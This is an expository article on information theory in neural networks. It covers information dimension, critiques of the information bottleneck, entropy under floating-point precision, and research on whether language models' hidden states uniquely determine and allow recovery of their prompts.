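Each halving of the grid step adds one bit to the input's entropy but only half a bit to the output's, because the output is exactly zero half of the time and a finer grid reveals nothing more about a zero. These growth rates are information dimensions, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959. If $\lfloor mX \rfloor/m$ is $X$ rounded down to a grid of step $1/m$, the information dimension is

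$$d(X) = \lim_{m\to\infty} \frac{H(\lfloor mX \rfloor / m)}{\log_2 m}.$$

A variable with finitely many values has dimension 0, and one with a density in $N$-dimensional space has dimension $N$. *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (2023) notes that a mixture of the two on a line has dimension equal to the weight of its continuous part. The ReLU therefore reduces the dimension from 1 to 1/2.

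The information dimension $d(X)$ replaces the number of coordinates in the earlier formula for grid entropy, which becomes $d(X)\log_2 m + h$, as Geiger and Kubin note in *Relative Information Loss* (2012). Stretching the activations changes only $h$, which matters less as the grid becomes finer.

Unlike $h$, information dimension cannot rise through an ordinary layer. Weighted sums and the usual activation functions never stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, and Geiger and Kubin show that any such function keeps a fraction $d(T)/d(X)$ of the information in its input. These fractions multiply from layer to layer. For example, suppose a second unit subtracts 1/2 from the ReLU's output and applies ReLU again. Its output is positive only when $X > 1/2$, so it keeps half of the information it receives, and the dimension falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

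Dimension also measures information loss in networks to which the theorem applies. Amjad and Geiger prove their result by showing that a layer's dimension is at least the width of the narrowest layer so far, counting the input as a layer. If the tanh network above received 12 continuous values instead of one of 4,096 fixed input vectors, its three-unit layer would have dimension 3. By this measure, the layer would lose three quarters of the input's information, while $I(X;T)$ remained infinite.

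Relative loss is a coarse measure. Rounding a continuous number to 256 equally likely levels keeps 8 bits, but the relative loss is 100% because the result has dimension 0. Taking $|x|$ loses one bit, the sign, but the relative loss is zero even if the task depends only on the sign.

### Consequences for the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning extends an older method of the same name. The method looks for a representation $T$, computed from $X$ with or without added randomness, that minimizes $I(X;T)$ while keeping $I(Y;T)$ above a chosen threshold. In practice, researchers usually combine the two terms into one objective and minimize

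$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(Y;T),$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the label.

Amjad and Geiger studied what happens when a deterministic network is trained on this objective. With continuous inputs and an activation function covered by their theorem, the first term is infinite for almost every setting of the weights, and the second is at most $\beta H(Y)$. The objective is therefore infinite for nearly all networks and can't be used to compare them. With finitely many inputs, both terms are constant for almost every setting, since a layer that separates all inputs also keeps all their label information. The objective's slope is then zero, so gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change the weights.

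ReLU networks can have finite values even for continuous inputs, but the objective is no easier to optimize. Amjad and Geiger give an example in which two ReLU units together compute

$$\max(0, x - a) - \max(0, x - a - b).$$

This function is 0 up to $a$, rises linearly to $b$ between $a$ and $a + b$, and then stays flat. Suppose that $b = 0.1$ and that $X$ is uniform over two intervals, [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1]. For any $a$ from 0.4 to 0.5, the slope lies in the gap between the intervals, so the output has two equally likely values and $I(X;T)$ is 1 bit. If $a$ is 0.39, part of the slope overlaps the first interval and $I(X;T)$ is infinite.

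They also found a problem that would remain if both terms were finite and varied smoothly. Invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, so the objective has the same value whether the classes are conveniently arranged or scrambled. In one of their examples, two networks have equal scores. A threshold at 1/2 recovers the class perfectly from the first network's output but gives no information about the class when applied to the second's.

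Several changes make the objective usable, such as adding noise to the layer or computing the two terms from a coarsely rounded copy of the layer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would make the two-pixel images whose sums are 1 and 1.001 nearly indistinguishable, reducing $I(X;T)$ from 2 bits to about 1.5. The value now depends on how far apart the activations are, so training can change it gradually.

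Networks trained with bottleneck-inspired objectives typically add noise and replace the mutual information terms with bounds that are easier to compute. Amjad and Geiger argue that these changes explain at least part of the networks' success. They also point to invertible image classifiers, which achieved state-of-the-art accuracy at the time without compressing the input. Information-theoretic compression is therefore not necessary for good classification, though it might still help some networks.

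*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) still lists this objection as one of the two main criticisms of the bottleneck theory. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the infinities technical artifacts of deterministic maps between continuous variables, and proposes a different objective whose infinite values are meaningful. But under the usual assumptions, infinity is the correct value of $I(X;T)$, as Amjad and Geiger stress, so a better estimator would not give a finite one.

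### Labels that are functions of the input

Adding noise does not solve every problem with the bottleneck. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) identifies three other problems that arise whenever the input determines the label, even if $I(X;T)$ is finite. Most classification datasets meet this condition, since each image usually appears once, with one label.

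Their analysis starts from two limits. $T$ cannot carry more information about the label than it carries about the input, or more than the label's entropy, $H(Y)$. A trivial representation that equals the correct label with probability $\alpha$ and is blank otherwise reaches the first limit. For ten equally common digits, $H(Y)$ is about 3.32 bits. If the representation is blank half of the time, $I(X;T)$ and $I(Y;T)$ are both about 1.66 bits, and no representation with the same $I(X;T)$ can have a higher $I(Y;T)$.

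This makes the bottleneck a poor guide to interesting representations. When an image classifier must compress, the objective doesn't favor merging border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots, because randomly discarding the label scores just as well.

The usual objective also fails to trace out the trade-off between compression and prediction. Kolchinsky and colleagues write it as maximizing $I(Y;T) - \lambda I(X;T)$. For every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, the best $T$ keeps all the label information and nothing else, so adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't change the solution. They propose squaring $I(X;T)$. When $I(X;T)$ and $I(Y;T)$ both equal $r$, the objective becomes $r - \lambda r^2$, which is largest at $r = 1/(2\lambda)$. With $r$ in bits, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 1 bit and $\lambda = 0.25$ gives 2 bits.

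They tested both versions on MNIST, using a network with noise in a two-unit layer. The usual objective gave only three kinds of solution: full label information with about 11.5 bits about the input, full label information with nothing more about the input, and no information. The squared objective gave solutions in between, with the digits grouped into fewer clusters as $\lambda$ increased. The groups had no evident meaning. One run with three clusters put 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs with the same $\lambda$ grouped the digits differently.

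*Opening the Black Box* also suggested that, within a single network, later layers lose some label information in exchange for more compression. If a network classifies every input correctly, its last hidden layer must carry all $H(Y)$ bits about the label, and by the data processing inequality every earlier layer must carry them too. Later layers can then be more compressed than earlier ones, but only without losing label information. This restriction did not apply to the task in *Opening the Black Box* because its labels were deliberately noisy.

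## What changes when inputs are discrete and numbers have finite precision?

The infinite values in the last section come from treating activations as real numbers with infinitely many digits. A computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, usually as a floating-point number, which is scientific notation in binary. The common 32-bit format, float32, has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits after the leading 1. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has the same number of sign and exponent bits but only 7 bits for the digits after the leading 1. A float32 number can therefore take at most $2^{32}$ values, about 4.3 billion, and a bfloat16 number at most $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

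On a computer, a layer maps one finite set to another. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) defines a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as a function from floating-point numbers to floating-point numbers that rounds after every addition and multiplication. Each layer of such a network is a fixed function on a finite set of states, so the proof that a function cannot raise discrete entropy applies, and $H(T_1) \ge H(T_2) \ge \dots$ holds exactly, even with rounding errors. This requires only that the computer add the numbers in the same order every time, which GPUs do not always do.

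Rounding is part of the function the layer computes. It maps each result to the nearest number the format can hold, so it can merge two results but cannot split one into two.

Rounding can also make a network separate inputs that it would merge in exact arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and adds from left to right. Then 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times. But 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101, because 100.8 rounds up. Park and colleagues prove that a transformer can use this effect to detect the order of its input tokens without the usual position signals, provided that all the tokens differ. It cannot detect the order of the first two tokens, because adding two numbers gives the same result in either order. The effect adds no information, because the layer's input already contained the order.

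### Capacity and entropy

A layer of 1,000 float32 activations takes up 32,000 bits of memory. That is its capacity, the entropy it would have if all $2^{32000}$ patterns were equally likely. Its actual entropy depends on which patterns occur and how often. If the input is one of $N$ equally likely examples, a deterministic layer produces at most $N$ different patterns, so

$$H(T) \le \log_2 N.$$

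With 10,000 examples, the layer's entropy can be at most 13.3 bits. Doubling the layer's width doubles its capacity to 64,000 bits but doesn't change this limit. Similarly, the number of possible prompts limits the entropy in a language model.

Even a single number rarely fills its capacity. *Noise Dimension of GAN* (2024) calculates that a standard Gaussian variable stored in float32 has about 26.55 bits of entropy, out of a possible 32. Daniels, D'Ambrosia and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropy of Floating Point Numbers*, derive an approximate formula for any continuous variable $X$ stored with $p$ significant binary digits (24 in float32 and 8 in bfloat16, counting the leading 1):

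$$H \approx p - \tfrac{1}{2} + h(X) - \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 |X|\big].$$

For a standard Gaussian this gives about 26.5 bits in float32 and 10.5 bits in bfloat16.

Multiplying $X$ by 4 raises both $h(X)$ and the average of $\log_2|X|$ by 2 bits, so the two changes cancel. Daniels and colleagues prove that rescaling leaves floating-point entropy approximately unchanged, as long as the numbers stay within the format's range. The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers grow in proportion to the numbers, so rounding $4X$ does not preserve the extra digits that it preserved on an evenly spaced grid.

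Adding a constant can lose information, however. Bfloat16 can hold every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. If a layer adds 256 to the equally likely inputs 0, 1, 4 and 5, the results are 256, 256, 260 and 260, and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. Subtracting 256 afterwards gives 0, 0, 4 and 4, not the original inputs.

The cap of $\log_2 N$ also affects estimates from samples. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, generated 1,000 random strings of independent bits and estimated the entropy from how often each string appeared. For fair bits, the true entropy equals the length of the string, which they varied from 1 to 20. The estimates began to fall below the true entropy at a length of about 8 and levelled off near $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, because almost every long string appeared only once. A measured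 entropy close to $\log_2 N$ therefore means that nearly all the sampled inputs produced different activations, and it gives only a lower limit on the entropy over all possible inputs.

### How rounding merges inputs

Let the inputs again be 0, 1, 4 and 5 with equal probability, and let a layer apply tanh.

| Input | tanh in float32 (to five places) | tanh in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
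| 1 | 0.76159 | 0.76172 |
| 4 | 0.99933 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.99991 | 1 |

Float32 keeps all four values distinct, so the entropy stays at 2 bits. In bfloat16, the largest number below 1 is 0.9961, because neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. Both tanh(4) and tanh(5) are closer to 1 than to 0.9961, so both round to 1. The merged pair has probability 1/2 and an internal entropy of 1 bit, so merging it lowers the entropy by half a bit, from 2 bits to 1.5.

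In float32, a later layer can enlarge the small remaining difference. Computing $1000(t - 0.999)$ from the tanh output $t$ gives about 0.33 for input 4 and 0.91 for input 5. In bfloat16, both tanh outputs round to 1, so the later layer returns the same result for both inputs, however large the multiplier. Float32 also rounds tanh to 1 for every input above about 9, so it would merge 10 and 11.

A second unit can prevent the loss. If it computes $\tanh(x/4)$, its outputs are about 0, 0.24, 0.76 and 0.85, which are all different in bfloat16, so the two units together keep the full 2 bits. Two inputs collide only if every unit in the layer gives the same output for both, so a wide layer can keep its inputs distinct even at low precision.

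Rounding also weakens the theorem that almost every setting of the weights separates all inputs. For the two-pixel images in the last section, the weights (1, 1.001) preserved 2 bits in exact arithmetic. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so the computer stores 1.001 as 1. This makes two of the sums equal, so only 1.5 bits remain.

### Exact measurements in low-precision networks

Since activations on a computer are discrete, a researcher can compute $I(X;T) = H(T)$ for a dataset by counting identical activation patterns. At full precision, the result is nearly always the same for every layer. *Measuring “Information”*, part of the documentation for the deep-bottleneck software project, explains that this happens because float32 activations almost never coincide.

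Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, made the exact values more informative by lowering the network's precision with quantization-aware training. After each layer's activation function, the program rounds each activation to the nearest of $2^k$ evenly spaced levels between the layer's minimum and maximum (256 levels when $k = 8$), and passes only the rounded value to the next layer. It still uses unrounded numbers to calculate the weight updates.

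Lorenzen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training has a compression phase, a period in which a layer's information about the input falls. *Opening the Black Box* had reported such a phase, and critics suspected that its estimation method was responsible. Lorenzen and colleagues trained the same network on the same 4,096 inputs, using tanh in one version and ReLU in another, and repeated each 8-bit experiment 50 times.

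In the 8-bit tanh network, most hidden layers stayed close to the maximum of 12 bits throughout training, and only the last hidden layer and the output layer showed compression. In the ReLU network, every hidden layer was below the maximum, but only the output layer showed a compression phase. The difference probably has the same cause as the collision of 4 and 5 above. As training pushes tanh units toward −1 or 1, more inputs map to the same level, whereas ReLU has no upper limit near which activations can cluster.

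They also varied the precision. At 32 bits, almost no information disappeared between layers. At 4 bits, the layers differed clearly in how much information they kept, but the networks fitted the data less well. A three-unit layer at 4 bits has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible patterns, the same as the number of inputs, so it could distinguish all the inputs only by using each pattern exactly once.

The MNIST experiments used an 8-bit ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. The two-unit layer can hold 16 bits, just short of the 16.1 bits needed to tell all 70,000 images apart. This network had small compression phases in its hidden layers but reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers kept almost all the information about the input. Compression can therefore occur even when information is measured exactly, but exact measurements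 are of little use for studying networks of ordinary width.

Nothnagel and Geiger question whether the measurements are reliable. An 8-bit layer with eight units has about $10^{19}$ possible patterns, and by their rule an accurate entropy estimate would require about $10^{35}$ samples. The objection does not apply to the task with 4,096 inputs, because those are all the possible inputs and no sampling is needed. For MNIST, the computed values are exact only for the 70,000 images in the collection, so the objection holds if the aim is to measure information about handwritten digits in general.

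To avoid the problem, Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1, and focused on layers of at most ten units. Such a layer has at most 1,024 patterns, few enough to estimate its information from 10,000 test images. Compression was common, and in most experiments with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the information at the end of training was at least 25% below its peak. Less information accompanied better accuracy in some cases and worse in others, with rank correlations between final information and accuracy ranging from −0.76 to 0.86 across architectures and datasets.

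In one of their networks, trained on pictures of clothing, the information in the last hidden layer rose late in training toward that of the layer before it. Under the data processing inequality, it could not exceed the earlier layer's value.

### Quantization inside the network and binning afterwards

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* used binning. After the network had run at full precision, the paper divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and recorded which interval each activation fell into. Binning doesn't change the values that the next layer receives, whereas a quantized network passes on the rounded values. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that quantization may look like the same step as binning in a different place.

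A network whose input $x$ is 0, 1, 4 or 5 shows the consequence. Its first layer computes $t = \tanh(x)$, and its second layer has two units, $\tanh(t)$ and $\tanh(1000(t - 0.999))$.

| Method | Entropy after the first layer | Entropy after the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Float32, exact values | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Float32, binned afterwards into 30 intervals | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Bfloat16 throughout, exact values | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

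Binning puts tanh(4) and tanh(5) into the same interval, just as bfloat16 rounds them to the same number. But the second layer of the float32 network still receives the unrounded values, and its amplifying unit maps them to about 0.32 and 0.72, which lie in different intervals. The binned entropy therefore rises by half a bit, although the network has neither gained nor lost information.

The input and layers form a Markov chain, $X \to T_1 \to T_2$, but Geiger points out that the binned layers need not form one. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues avoid this problem in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) by training networks with very low-precision activations. Because the rounding is part of the network, the data processing inequality holds across its successive layers.

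Networks that narrow and then widen again show the same contrast. Geiger describes a binned study of a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units. Throughout training, the estimated information about the input was higher in the second 12-unit layer than in the two-unit layer before it, because 12 units have many more possible combinations of intervals. Lorenzen and colleagues trained an 8-bit network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4, 2, 4 and 8 units on MNIST. The final 4-unit and 8-unit layers had almost the same information as the two-unit layer before them.

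Binning can come close to the exact values when the bins are small. Lorenzen and colleagues found that 256 bins gave almost the same results as 8-bit quantization for the tanh network. Goldfeld and colleagues show that as the bins shrink, the estimates for the network in *Opening the Black Box* approach the true value of 12 bits at every stage of training. But coarse bins can give badly wrong estimates. When Lorenzen and colleagues used only 30 bins for the full-precision ReLU network, a later layer appeared to have more information about the label than an earlier one.

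Engineers often quantize a network only after training it. Lorenzen and colleagues compare this to binning, and it leaves the network's behaviour during training unmeasured. But if the finished network passes rounded activations from layer to layer, its exact entropies obey the inequality, regardless of when the rounding was introduced.

Collisions depend on whether the activations are rounded as well as the weights. Rounding the weights replaces one function with another, which may still map different inputs to different outputs. In language models, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found no collisions between prompts after rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found that 4-bit activations brought the representations of some prompts very close together, most often in the final third of the layers.

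## Do language models lose information about their prompts?

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts of any given length. A language model maps each prompt to nearly continuous activations. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, computes 4,096 numbers per token position at every layer. As with the two-pixel images discussed earlier, the model loses information about its prompts only if different prompts produce the same activations.

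Some parts of a transformer map different vectors to the same output. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations in GPT-2 and many other models, first subtracts their mean, so it gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13). But this merges two prompts only if they produce such a pair of vectors, and a finite set of prompts produces only scattered points in a space of thousands of dimensions.

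Different prompts also often get the same answer. This isn't a collision either, because the model chooses its next token in a later step, which discards nearly all the information in the final activations.

### Why collisions are exceptional

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, proves that a transformer gives every prompt a different state at the last token position, with probability 1. The model predicts the next token from this state. The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each position draws on earlier positions but not later ones.

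Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-position state for prompt $s$ when the weights are $\theta$. The first step of the proof is to show that $r$ is real-analytic in $\theta$, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are functions built from them by addition, multiplication, composition, or division by something that is never zero. A transformer with a smooth activation function consists entirely of such operations.

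Two prompts $s$ and $s'$ collide when the following function is zero:

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So if one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different last states, almost every setting does. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off the rest of the network, so that the last state is a vector for the last token plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, they set one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) to attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ.

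A single unit shows why smoothness matters. It multiplies its input by a weight $w$ and then applies an activation function. With ReLU, the inputs 1 and 2 both produce 0 for every negative $w$, so half of all possible weights cause a collision. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. GELU also gives some pairs of numbers the same output, because it dips below zero before levelling off. But the outputs for inputs 1 and 2 are equal only at $w = 0$ and $w \approx -0.51$, and a weight drawn from a Gaussian has zero probability of hitting either value exactly.

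There are finitely many pairs of prompts when the vocabulary is finite and prompt length is capped, so the set of weights for which at least one pair collides still has zero volume, as in the simpler networks discussed earlier.

Training could move the weights into this exceptional set. With the loss $\theta^2/2$, for instance, a gradient step of size 1 sends every $\theta$ to exactly 0. To rule this out for transformers, Nikolaou and colleagues study the Jacobian determinant of the update $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. The determinant is also real-analytic, and they find weights at which it is not zero, so it vanishes only on a set with no volume. The update therefore cannot send a set of weights that has volume into one that has none. If the weights had a probability density before the step, they still have one afterwards, so their probability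 of landing in the exceptional set remains zero. The argument holds for any finite number of steps and any choice of training batches.

In this idealized network, entropy is constant across layers. The last-position state at the final layer is a function of the full layer state at any earlier depth. If that final state determines the prompt, every earlier layer state does too, so $H(T) = H(X)$ at every layer. This holds whether the network's weights are random or trained.

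### Assumptions and exceptions

The theorem assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, that training uses step sizes smaller than 1, and that the computation uses real numbers. It also requires a real-analytic activation function, which all 18 models in the paper's survey have, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Nikolaou and colleagues also describe exceptions. Giving two tokens the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the input) forces a collision, because replacing one token with the other then changes nothing. Giving two positions the same vector can also cause a collision if the other weights suppress every other signal of position. The proof doesn't cover quantization or non-smooth functions such as ReLU, although a network that uses them need not have collisions.

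In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Mikael von Strauss extends the theorem and adds that it does not cover training that clips weights or gradients or updates the weights at low precision. Developers of large models routinely clip gradients and use 16-bit arithmetic, so experiments are needed to determine whether their models have collisions in practice.

### Searching for collisions

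Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two collections of mostly web text and a collection of Python code. They compared the last-position states of all pairs, about 5 billion in total, and counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its states was below 0.000001. They found no collisions in any model at any layer. The table gives the distance between the two closest states in four of the models.

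| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

They then searched where collisions seemed most likely. They took the 10 prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results, again finding no collision. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model. That number fits Gemma 3, whose vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, but GPT-2 Small, the other model tested, has only about 50,000, which would give roughly 13 billion pairs.

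Another test used 10,000 prompts that call for the same next word. Each began with a different Wikipedia passage and ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, yet the closest last-layer states were still between 3.5 and 18.9 apart, depending on the model. The last-layer states retained differences between the passages that didn't affect the predicted word.

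Von Strauss searched for pairs of states that were identical bit for bit in Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and bfloat16 activations, and found none. Rounding the stored activations to 8 bits also produced none, but rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 identical pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deep layers.

The 4-bit grid was very coarse, with 16 levels per layer spread over a range set by the layer's largest activation. If that activation is 30, the levels are 4 apart, and every activation smaller than 2 in size becomes zero. Von Strauss derives a distance beyond which rounding cannot merge two states. Rounding to a grid with step $\delta$ moves each of $d$ activations by at most $\delta/2$, so it moves the whole state by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states more than $\sqrt{d}\,\delta$ apart therefore cannot merge. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a largest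 activation of 30, this distance is 256 for 4 bits and about 15 for 8 bits. Closer states may also remain distinct.

Von Strauss binned the activations by rounding them after the model had run, so these collisions did not occur inside the network. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits because they rounded only the weights.

### Recovering the prompt from the states

Even if a state determines the prompt, finding that prompt requires a search. Nikolaou and colleagues use an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the states at every token position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It then keeps that token and finds each later token in the same way. For 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are about $10^{94}$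 possible prompts. To save time, SipIt uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and 90% of the prompts were meaningful sentences while the rest were random tokens. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered every 10-token prompt tested on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights.

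SipIt cannot work from the last position's state alone. The theorem implies that this state determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, mistakenly describes SipIt as needing only the last state. Bell's method, which reads a full sequence of states, recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly, but none after Bell added a certain kind of noise to the states. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a trained decoder that uses a single last-position state, but it recovers the prompt's meaning rather than its exact tokens.

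A search can fail to recover a prompt even if no other prompt produces the same hidden states. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched for 10-token prompts using GPT-2's last-layer states at every position. With standard settings, the search recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly. It recovered 97.5% with twice as many search steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens per position instead of 2,000. Common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours, caused most of the errors.

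Słowikowski and Majewski also fed the recovered tokens back into the model. Correct prompts reproduced the original states almost perfectly, while the total mismatch for incorrect ones was about ten orders of magnitude larger. The states were therefore enough to tell the right prompt from the wrong one, but the search had failed to find the right one. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts on which they compared the two methods.

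### How many prompts one state can distinguish

Real numbers have room for any number of prompts, but stored activations do not. A last-position state of 4,096 activations with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so it has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits per token. The number of possible prompts exceeds the number of possible states once the length passes

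$$\frac{65{,}536}{16.97} \approx 3{,}860 \text{ tokens}.$$

Beyond this length, some different prompts must produce the same state at the last position. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, and telling all prompts of that length apart would take about 2.2 million bits, 33 times what the state can hold.

Collisions probably begin earlier, because activations use some bit patterns more often than others. If each activation followed a Gaussian distribution, it would have only about 10.5 bits of entropy by Daniels and colleagues' formula, and random prompts would have to start colliding by the time they were about 2,530 tokens long. But nearly all random prompts are gibberish. If ordinary text carries about 3 bits per token, counting alone does not guarantee collisions between plausible prompts until they are about 22,000 tokens long.

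The bound is consistent with the theorem, which assumes real numbers. It is also consistent with the searches, because it proves that colliding prompts exist without identifying any. The prompts in von Strauss's length experiments had at most 512 tokens, and telling such prompts apart takes only about 8,700 bits. Even for much longer prompts, a few hundred billion pairs are a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

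The bound also applies only to a single position, which can receive information from other positions as depth increases. Each token adds 65,536 bits to the full layer state but takes only 17 bits to identify, so there are always enough possible full states for every prompt to have a different one.

Some prompts nearly collide at much shorter lengths. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a prompt with a copy that repeats its last token once. They prove that the two prompts' last-position states become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, provided that the model's position signals fade with distance.

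If an attention head averages over all positions, rounding can make its output the same for two different prompts. A 0 followed by twenty 1s averages 0.9524, and a 0 followed by twenty-one 1s averages 0.9545. In bfloat16, both averages round to 0.9531. A real model has many heads and other signals that may separate the two prompts. Still, the closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected were of this kind, mostly code snippets that differed only in the number of blank lines at the end.

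Barbero and colleagues connect this effect to copying errors. They asked Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, for the last digit of a row of 1s ending in 0, and it began to answer 1 once the row reached about 300 digits. A hint to check carefully improved its answers considerably, which suggests that the 0 was still available somewhere in the network.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use a similar count for a different purpose. They consider a transformer with $d$ activations per position, all of size at most $r$, that cannot distinguish values closer than $\varepsilon$. From inputs with $m$ positions, it can generate at most

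$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different output sequences if it always picks the most likely next token. The expression in brackets is roughly the number of values that one activation can take. With $2^{16}$ values, 4,096 activations and one position, the formula gives the same $2^{65{,}536}$ as before.

This theorem limits the number of possible outputs but does not count colliding prompts. Two prompts can lead to the same output from different states, as the "lazy dog" prompts did for one word. The theorem also allows arbitrary vectors as inputs instead of real tokens. With real tokens, the limit is much lower, because a deterministic model cannot produce more outputs than it has prompts.

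Meyer and colleagues tested their prediction by optimizing one to five input vectors until a model with fixed weights reproduced a given text. This often worked up to a certain text length, beyond which the success rate fell sharply. In the model they plotted, this length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Across models, the basic bound allowed texts about 8 to 20 times longer than the models reproduced.

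### What this means for interpretability

Researchers often study a layer with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the prompt from the layer's activations. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) uses a linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of activations, to identify the previous token from a transformer's states. The probe's loss rises from 2.16 nats at layer 10, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 9 equally likely tokens, to 3.98 nats at layer 12, equivalent to about 54 tokens.

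This result shows only that the token has become harder to read with weighted sums, not that the network has forgotten it. By the theorem, the last-position state in an idealized network still determines every token of the prompt. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) gives a clearer case from models trained on arithmetic. A probe designed to read digits arranged in a circle was much less accurate at reading the result than the models were at the task. The paper concludes that the models represented the digits in another format.

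Nikolaou and colleagues go further and argue that missing information is never the reason a probe fails. This follows if there are no collisions. But the counting bound means that a single 16-bit state may have lost some information about a prompt of many thousands of tokens.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Since even a network with random weights almost surely keeps the whole prompt, a sufficiently powerful probe could read any property of the prompt from any layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a probe can read the direction of cause and effect from a model's last-position state when the model's yes-or-no answers do not express it. To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the output changes.

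Bell measured a related mismatch in five pretrained models, between the directions in activation space that capture how the states of different prompts differ and the directions in which small changes most affect the predicted next token. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. Some of what distinguishes prompts therefore lies in directions that have little effect on the predicted next token.

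Distances between states are also a poor measure of information. In the table above, the smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B grows 620-fold from the first layer to the last. But all 100,000 prompts already have different states at the first layer, so identifying one of them takes $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits at every layer. Much of the growth comes from larger activations. Von Strauss found that activations get larger with depth, and that the distances stay roughly constant when divided by the average size of the states.

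*TIDE* (2026) describes a "contextual collapse" in which a model gives similar states to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "their" and "there". The distances between these states remain small through most layers and grow in the last few. Small distances can easily be mistaken for lost information, but the states are still distinct.

Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that deep layers "store richer information", which would explain why SipIt's search takes only slightly longer there. But by their theorem, deep layers cannot hold more information about the prompt than earlier ones. Larger gaps between states may instead make the right token easier to find.

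## Why do measured values rise and fall from layer to layer?

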